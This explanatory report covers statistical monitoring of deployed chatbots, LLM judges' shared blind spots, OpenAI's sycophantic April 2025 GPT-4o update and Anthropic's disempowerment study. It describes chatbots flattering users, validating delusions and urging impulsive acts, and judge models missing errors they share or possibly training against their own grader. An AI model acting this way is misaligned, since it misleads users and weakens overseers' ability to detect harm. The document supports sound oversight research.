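The remedy is to limit the chance of a false alarm over all checks together. One simple way is to divide a 5% allowance into ever smaller shares. The first check gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and check number $t$ gets 5% divided by $t(t+1)$. However many checks there are, the shares never add up to more than 5%. Statisticians have found tighter bounds, known as confidence sequences, which satisfy

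$$P\left(\bar{R}_t \ge L_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\bar{R}_t$ is the true average rate of harm from the start of monitoring to check $t$, $L_t$ is the lower bound calculated from the data, and $\delta$ is the allowance. The company can check as often as it likes and stop at any time.

Checking repeatedly requires a wider margin. If the company repeated the worked example every week, the formula that Merad and colleagues use would give a margin of about 0.025 points after 20 weeks, even if tuned to be tightest then. A single check planned in advance for week 20 would need only 0.015 points.

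A larger problem is that the bound applies to the average since monitoring began. Merad and colleagues warn that a long stable period delays detection of later drift. Suppose the weekly threshold is 0.40% and the harm rate rises to 0.50%. By their formula, an alarm would typically come after about 3 weeks if the rate had been 0.50% from the start. If 20 weeks at 0.36% came first, the alarm would come about 15 weeks after the rise, and for the first 8 of those weeks the true average would still be at or below the threshold. Merad and colleagues suggest averaging over a recent window instead. A chatbot company could also restart the average whenever it releases an update. But each restart needs its own false-alarm allowance, and ten restarts at 5% each would have a combined false-alarm chance of about 40% if they were independent.

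### The alarm and its experiments

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the corrected estimate with such a bound. Their method, PPRM, compares a system's performance in service with a baseline measured beforehand. An alarm goes off when

$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon$$

where $U_0$ is an upper bound on the baseline rate of error or harm, and $\epsilon$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. Using a lower bound for the present and an upper bound for the past means that uncertainty about either one delays the alarm rather than setting it off. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the allowances for the two bounds.

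Zhang and colleagues call this guarantee assumption-free because it holds however bad the automated labels are and however conditions change. It still requires the human labels to be right, and the cases with and without human labels at each step to be independent random draws from the same traffic. The weight given to the automated labels may depend only on earlier data. The main version also needs at least one human label at every step.

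In the experiments, each step had one true label and 15 automated ones. One test tracked a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions from standard benchmarks. From step 200, the researchers gave it harder questions, chosen because a larger model had got them wrong. In another test, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures.

| Test | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with PPRM |
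|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | step 600 | step 800 | step 760 |
| Harder questions | step 280 | step 530 | step 500 |
| Harder questions, with GPT-4.1 supplying the automated labels | step 280 | step 530 | step 450 |

PPRM cut the delay in the main question-answering test from 250 steps to 220, or 12%, and using GPT-4.1 cut it by about a third. A method that used no labels from deployment raised no alarm on the noisy images. When the labelling model was inaccurate, PPRM performed about as well as a method using only true labels, if it could adjust the weight. With a fixed weight it could do worse, partly because the corrected estimate can fall below 0 or above 1, and allowing for that wider range loosens the bound.

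The delays are counted in steps, so their length in days depends on how fast people label. A company that checked 50 conversations a day, one per step, would get through 220 steps in under five days. But monitoring a chatbot for flattery is harder than these experiments, because benchmark questions have agreed answers and the errors were probably much more common than one output in 300. In the weekly example, even the quick three-week alarm used 15,000 human labels, which would take 1,250 hours at five minutes each. The experiments also generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delays.

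### Single conversations and sources of risk

PPRM detects when harm has become more common, but it cannot stop a particular harmful reply. Schirmer and colleagues studied a step-by-step monitor that can, and compared its single fixed threshold with more complex sequential tests. On incorrect mathematical solutions, the tests sometimes caught more errors, but the fixed threshold raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through the solution. The quality of the signal again mattered more than the choice between these methods. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of the errors when it used a separate checking model, and about half when it used the answering model's own confidence.

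A company could use both methods, since one limits the damage within a conversation and the other shows whether the service as a whole is getting worse. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such drift may come from the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, user feedback, or the refusal policy. An alarm about the overall rate does not show which one changed.

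Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, try to locate the source of risk by dividing it into parts due to data, hardware and the model or algorithm, and setting a limit for each. Their method predicts how the monitored system will behave, measures how unlikely the actual behaviour was, and updates the estimates of the three parts. If one exceeds its limit, the response targets that component, for instance by restricting access to an unreliable source of documents.

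They illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant says confidently, without a source, that two drugs need no special monitoring. The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the remaining 4% probability, or 3.2, which exceeds the threshold of 2.5 and prompts an investigation. If the 4% prediction is accurate, however, about 40,000 in every million answers will exceed the threshold even when nothing has changed. Surprise is also a poor signal of longstanding harm, because a chatbot that has always flattered its users will score low on surprise when it flatters them again.

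The numbers in the example are invented, and the paper's mathematical guarantees depend on strong conditions, such as well-calibrated risk estimates and interventions that work. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify a single cause. For now, operators could take the simpler approach of calculating the corrected rate separately for each model version, language or document source, which would show where harm is concentrated. They could then switch off a suspected cause for a random share of users to test whether it is responsible.

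### Disputed labels and samples that are not random

The correction assumes the human labels are correct. If a stricter team of reviewers read the same 5,000 outputs and called 27 harmful instead of 18, the corrected rate would be 0.54% instead of 0.36%. The difference is more than twice the margin of error, which covers chance in sampling but not disagreement over what counts as harm. Reviewers who wrongly labelled even 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful would add 0.10 percentage points to the rate.

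Merad and colleagues say their software does not yet handle experts who disagree with each other or change their minds. Until it does, a company could have two teams label part of each sample and report each team's rate. If both rates are above the threshold, the disagreement does not affect the decision. If only one is, someone has to settle the definition, and more labels will not help.

The sample also has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. Labels from a company's review queue cost nothing extra, but they may not meet this requirement. If reviewers in the example had read only flagged outputs, they would have confirmed 17 of the 20, implying a rate of 0.34%, and could not have found any missed cases. A company can sample flagged outputs more heavily if it reweights the results, as Meta does for prevalence. With 1,000 labels on flagged outputs and 4,000 on the rest,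 the margin in the example would fall from 0.08 points to roughly 0.045. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty would come from missed cases, because the 4,000 labels would find fewer than one on average. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) describes an alarm that stays valid under repeated checks while the system chooses which cases to send for labelling.

The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. According to Merad and colleagues, this is the assumption that fails most often in practice, usually because the labels are older. A population stability index on the monitor's scores might detect that conversations have changed since the labelling, but checking whether the monitor's errors have also changed requires new labels.

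### Language models as judges

Many companies now use language models to judge the output of other models. If a judge has the same blind spots as the model it reviews, it will approve that model's mistakes. Prediction-powered inference partly protects against this, because human labels reveal the judge's errors whatever their cause. But the human-labelled sample has to contain some of those errors. If 100 outputs in a million fall into a shared blind spot, a random sample of 5,000 will include none of them about 61% of the time. The human reviewers must also work without seeing the judge's verdict, or they may adopt its mistakes.

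Good evidence shows that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Some judges also clearly overrated models from their own provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a GPT model that grades clinical text written by another GPT model may miss errors that both tend to make.

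Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. A company that sends its reviewers only the items on which models disagree would miss these errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*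 (2026) also finds that checks based on agreement fail when models share a consistent mistake.

The same problem makes it less useful to have a second model reread the first one's alerts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that the two agreed with each other more than with human labels. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judges' confident errors, and passing cases from one type to the other brought only small gains.

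Judges can also be very consistent and still biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models available by April 2026, including several in wide commercial use. Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its verdict when given the same pair of answers again, but when the answers were shown in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Raw agreement with people, the usual measure of a judge's quality, was also misleading. On a set of human preferences between answers, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48.

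A judge's agreement score depends heavily on the type of question. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on questions with objectively correct answers and 0.49 on human preferences. Part of that gap may reflect disagreement among the people who gave the preferences. Flattery and dependence seem closer to the second kind of question, so good results on factual tests are weak evidence of how well a judge will detect them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that general ability did not predict how well a model judged safety, and that the best judge in one language was not necessarily the best in another.

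More encouragingly, an automated judge with a clear written definition can come close to the consistency of human reviewers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, six people labelled 90 responses, two to each response. Their kappa with one another was 0.76, and their kappa with the judge was 0.71. But 90 responses are too few to measure how often the judge would raise false alarms in a million ordinary conversations.

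Some failures come from how companies set up the judge, and these are easier to fix. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) points out that standard instructions for judges leave out the policy the chatbot was supposed to follow and the tools it used. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge became far too lenient when most of its worked examples were acceptable answers. This raised the measured accuracy on one set of questions by 27 points, although the answers had not changed. An equal excess of rejected examples did not have the opposite effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not correct the judge's mistakes on individual cases.

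Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, not live services, where the judge may change. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that newer or larger judges were not uniformly more reliable. On a dashboard, a switch to a new judge could look like a sudden change in the chatbot's behaviour. To tell the two apart, a company can run both judges on the same conversations for a while, have people label a fresh random sample, and use those labels to calculate a separate correction for each judge.

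## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: good metrics against testers' misgivings

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, or eager to please users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fuller account, adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

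Users complained immediately. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates, which included the March version the company had just restored, as too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

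### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the update before releasing it. One was an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users still on the old one.

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
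| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, usage | Users liked the update and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

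No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of the process.

The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If this reporting is right, the warning was fairly specific, and OpenAI had less excuse for discounting it.

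### Why users' ratings pointed the wrong way

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

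A simple example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

$$0.5(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w$$

The flattering reply scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.43. If $w$ starts at 0.20 and each of two changes adds 0.15, either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead, but both together put the flattering reply ahead, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

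The A/B test could not reveal the sycophancy either, because it relied largely on users' approval, which OpenAI had also trained the model to earn. A larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely. An indicator of harm should get worse as the harm grows, but users' ratings improved. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Anthropic later found that users also tend to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably in the moment.

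Averages can hide strong objections too. If 60% of users slightly prefer a flattering version and 10% find it intolerable, a count of preferences will favour launching it. This may partly explain why the update did well in the A/B test and then drew such an angry response.

However, user ratings are probably not the original source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small, and none was trained on ratings from a live service. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's explanation of why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the version before it.

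### The launch decision

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" when the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests were good. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting those results over the testers.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, and A/B tests were the usual way to show that an update was an improvement, but nobody had decided how many uneasy testers should delay a launch or what should happen after such a delay. OpenAI had also released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, too few to establish how often a tester's unease turns out to be justified.

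OpenAI could also have delayed the launch briefly to investigate. Suppose 5% of the old version's replies met a written definition of flattery and 10% of the new version's did. Reviewers who labelled about 430 replies from each version would have had an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At five minutes a reply, the labelling would have taken about 72 hours of work, or two days for six people. The real difference was probably larger, since users noticed it immediately, and a larger difference takes fewer labels to detect.

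### Letting misgivings block a launch

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing ...". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try an update early.

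One objection to a veto based on somebody's impression is that it will be inconsistent, and there is some evidence for this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people and a language model labelled the same conversations, and people agreed with the model more often than with one another. The paper shows that this pattern would arise if the model were right 93% of the time and each person 84%. People would then agree with the model in about 79% of cases and with each other in about 73%.

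Testers who can veto an update may also hesitate to delay a popular one when their managers have a target for user growth. By April 2025, how often users returned had become an important measure at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

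A company can reduce both problems by deciding in advance how many objections trigger a delay. Suppose eight testers try each update. Each tester has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless update and a 50% chance of objecting to a harmful one.

| Objections needed for a delay | Harmless updates delayed | Harmful updates delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | over 99% |
| 2 | 19% | 96% |
| 3 | 4% | 86% |
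| 4 | 0.5% | 64% |

Requiring three objections would catch most harmful updates and rarely delay a harmless one, even though each tester is unreliable. These figures assume that the testers judge independently, so they should write down their views before they see the A/B results or discuss the update. A delay could prompt a review of sampled replies, after which someone outside the product team would decide by a fixed deadline whether to release the update, and record the reasons. Bank supervisors similarly ask that the experts who challenge a model have independence and standing. In its May account, OpenAI commits to weighing testers' views but does not specify how many objections would delay an update or who may overrule them.

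Testers remain useful even after a company has a sycophancy test, because a test covers only problems that somebody has already defined. In April 2025, testers noticed that something was wrong before OpenAI had a way to measure it.

### Tests for sycophancy

Some experts were astonished that OpenAI had no sycophancy test in 2025, since Anthropic had built one in 2022. Yang and colleagues used three published tests: opinion questions by Perez and colleagues, SycEval, and *ELEPHANT* (2025).

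| Test | Procedure | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion questions | A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports | The model picks the user's side |
| SycEval | The model answers a question about mathematics or medicine, and the user disputes the answer with increasingly elaborate arguments | The model abandons a correct answer |
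| ELEPHANT | A user asks for personal advice or describes a conflict | The model validates the user, softens its criticism, accepts the user's framing, or sides with whoever is asking |

ELEPHANT takes many of its conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models tested approved of the behaviour in 42% of the cases where the forum had condemned it. The forum's verdict is only one community's opinion, but part of the test depends less on it because researchers present the same conflict from each side. If a model clears both narrators of blame, its answers contradict each other.

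Sycophancy tests can produce opposite results. Klem and Peters (2026) note in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. A model may resist siding with users in personal conflicts but defer to them on arithmetic, so a company that tracks only one score can miss a change in the behaviour that score doesn't measure.

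Definitions of sycophancy also differ on warmth. ELEPHANT counts emotional validation as sycophancy, while accepting that validation is sometimes appropriate. *SyPS* (2026) counts empathy only if the reply also endorses the user's framing or conclusion. Its automated judge agreed with human labels 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for rating conversations, found that three language models could reliably tell a chatbot set up to be highly sycophantic from one set up not to be. That is easier than noticing that an update is slightly off.

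Even a judge that agrees fairly well with people can badly misestimate how common sycophancy is. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests models that remember earlier conversations, compared its judge with human labels on 50 replies. Precision was 83%, sensitivity 81% and kappa 0.54. These figures imply that the judge correctly flagged 25 of 31 sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones.

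In ordinary use, sycophantic replies would be a much smaller share. If the true rate were 9%, a judge with the same error rates would flag 31% of replies, and only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. If the true rate then halved, the flagged share would fall only to 29%. Nineteen acceptable replies are too few to estimate the false positive rate well, but the judge's count of sycophantic replies would clearly need correcting with human labels.

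### Measurements of deployed chatbots

OpenAI published its first sycophancy comparison in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The similar results suggest the offline test tracked real use reasonably well. But OpenAI gave only relative changes for real traffic, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was. The card's section on sycophancy also gives no score that would block a launch.

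OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same automated judge produced both the reward and the later measurements, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that judge flags as sycophantic.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports absolute rates of sycophancy, measured by an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were a much more common topic than spirituality and accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations. A threshold of, say, 10% on the overall rate would not have triggered an alert about either topic.

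Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of other conversations. If pushback has the same effect on every topic, that difference adds only about half a percentage point to the sycophancy rate for relationships. Most of the gap between relationships and other topics must then have other causes, perhaps including the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions. The company warns that its classifier may make mistakes, and its staff checked only a small subset of the results by hand.

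Outside researchers cannot sample private conversations, so they send test prompts instead. Most use an API, the connection intended for software developers, although the public uses the apps. Klem and Peters gave the same ELEPHANT prompts to four models through both. Pooling the four kinds of sycophancy gives these rates:

| Model | Through the API | In the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64% | 82% |
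| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68% | 61% |

These rates are far higher than Anthropic's 9%, partly because the prompts concentrate on conflicts in which the user was at fault and because softened criticism counts as sycophancy. They do not estimate how common sycophancy is in ordinary use. But three of the four models were more sycophantic in the form most people use than through the API, so monitoring that tests only the API could miss a problem caused by the product's own instructions or other features.

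Tests of single replies can also miss sycophancy that develops later in a conversation. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the share of replies that matched the user's opinion rose from 22% to 71% during conversations in which the user argued directly for a position.

OpenAI can now test an update more realistically before launch. Its 2026 paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders then estimate how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur after release. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least that factor, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 using OpenAI's usual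 difficult prompts.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tracks 20 behaviours, including emotional reliance but not sycophancy as such. OpenAI could add a grader for sycophancy and have testers compare some replies from the replay with the originals, without knowing which model wrote each.

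## Anthropic's disempowerment study: classifying a harm that users may not notice

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery at once and complained, but if a chatbot convinces a user that her colleagues are spying on her, she may never complain, because she believes the chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

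### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not truly her own, or her actions conflict with her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. It might also draft a public comment that misrepresents her view, and she might submit it because she is short of time.

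Transcripts seldom show what somebody values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. Sharma and colleagues compare this with the potential a doctor has to disempower patients by controlling their access to medicines and shaping how they understand their illnesses. A good doctor has this potential but acts in the patient's interest. A high rating therefore doesn't mean that Claude harmed anyone.

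The study rates three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe:

| Kind of potential | None | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude is accurate and admits uncertainty | Claude validates questionable beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Value judgment distortion | Claude helps the user clarify her own values | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude |
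| Action distortion | The user stays in control | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

The ratings depend on the user's behaviour as well as Claude's. For example, the instructions for rating reality distortion as severe describe a user who rarely or never pushes back, so the same reply could be rated severe with a trusting user and moderate with a sceptical one.

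Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" on the same scale: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. They did not count any of these as disempowerment, but they expected them to make it more likely.

### Checking the classifier

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of the remaining 110,233 conversations, 7% of the total.

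The filter saves money but misses some cases. On 5,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, it discarded 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it discarded the same share in the main sample, the actual number of such conversations would be about 14% higher than the study found.

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 labels. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because if the person's labels were spread evenly over the four levels, a classifier that always answered "moderate" would come within one level 75% of the time. With only one labeller, the 74% can't be compared with how often two people would agree, and a second person might have agreed with Opus in some of the cases where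 the first did not.

Fifty conversations are also far too few to check the rate of a rare harm. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. If it wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the conversations that passed the filter, about 1,100 of those cases would be false. Even a perfect score on 50 conversations could not rule out a false positive rate of up to about 6%. More human labels from a random sample could correct the count, but to protect users' privacy, Anthropic's staff did not read the conversations in the main sample. The 50 that the labeller read came from user feedback.

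Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates. The figures are better suited to comparing topics or periods, if the classifier's errors stay roughly constant.

### How often the classifier found it

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
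| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Action distortion is the most common of the three distortions at the moderate level but the least common at the severe level, so a company that tracked only severe cases would probably give it the least attention.

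Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Rates also vary by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

Opus also flagged signs of actual disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, there were signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and some of these users had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships as a result. In 0.018%, or about 270, there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Typically, a user had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Opus flagged no cases of actual disempowerment involving value judgments.

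Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since people may regret something later without returning to tell Claude. That seems likely, but they had only a handful of confirmed examples to test this part of the classifier on, so some of the cases it found may be false positives.

Both potential and actual disempowerment were generally more common where the amplifying factors were more severe, so these factors might serve as leading indicators. The evidence is weak because Opus rated both the factors and the disempowerment from the same transcript. If a user's desperate tone raised all of Opus's ratings, the ratings would be correlated even if dependence did not lead to disempowerment. A better test would be whether signs of dependence in one month predict distorted beliefs or regretted actions in later months.

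### A rising trend with several explanations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues tracked the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued gradually over several months, and a change caused by the models alone would probably have been more sudden. A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving feedback.

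Better models could have caused part of the rise by giving users less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 30 are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about failures such as broken code. If a new model halves the failures, users rate only 750 conversations, and the potentially disempowering share rises from 3% to 4% even though there are still only 30 such conversations.

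Anthropic could avoid this problem by classifying a random sample of all conversations every month and keeping only the totals. The resulting trend would not depend on which users chose to give feedback.

### When satisfaction rises with the harm

For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that were not their own, but it remained above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

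The drop partly results from how the study identified these cases. Regret is one of the main signs of actual action distortion, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The result for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers had found no confirmed examples to test that classifier on. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, because they suggest that people can be misled without noticing.

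An alert that triggers when satisfaction falls would not detect an increase in these conversations, and training on user ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could make them more common. The ratings do not prove that users prefer to be disempowered, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply, and those who give feedback may differ from other users.

Asking users later might help detect some of these harms. A week after Claude drafts a difficult message, a company could ask the user whether she sent it and whether she would send it again. This would not work for false beliefs, because a user who still thinks her colleagues are spying on her will be grateful for Claude's help. Someone else has to compare what Claude told her with the evidence.

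### Clio: summarising conversations without reading them

To see what the flagged conversations had in common, Sharma and colleagues used the methods of Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations without having people read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out names and other private details. Software then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description. Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

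Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly. People also checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common error was omitting part of a long conversation that covered several topics.

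These tests show that Clio is good at sorting conversations by topic. They are weaker evidence that it can describe how a user gradually came to depend on Claude, perhaps over hundreds of messages. During development, Sharma and colleagues found that some descriptions of groups did not match the transcripts perfectly.

### Privacy against detail

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. A model omits private details from each summary and again from each group's description. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users, and another model removes any descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, but in none of the final descriptions.

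The minimum group size also hides rare harms. If Clio discarded groups with fewer than 50 conversations, a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of 100,000, too few for analysts to see it as a separate group. They would need a sample of at least 500,000. Even the 1.5 million conversations in the disempowerment study included only about 250 with severe potential for action distortion, enough for at most five groups of 50.

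A single dangerous conversation will not form a group, however large the sample is. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. This gives Anthropic more detail but reduces users' privacy, which seems easier to justify for organised fraud than for someone who may be too attached to a chatbot and has broken no rule.

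### Finding harms that nobody had defined

Unlike a fixed indicator, clustering can reveal a pattern that nobody was looking for. Clio once grouped many conversations from different accounts that all asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so there was no reason for a monitor that scored them one at a time to flag any of them. Staff investigated the accounts, found they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them.

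Sharma and colleagues also used clustering to develop some of the categories in the disempowerment study. They had a model summarise anything in users' feedback conversations that related to power or independence, grouped the summaries, and used the groups and their own reasoning to define these categories.

Clusters can also reveal a classifier's mistakes. One group of conversations flagged for treating Claude as an authority included users who wanted Claude to call *them* "Master". Tamkin and colleagues similarly found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged harmless discussions of Dungeons & Dragons combat.

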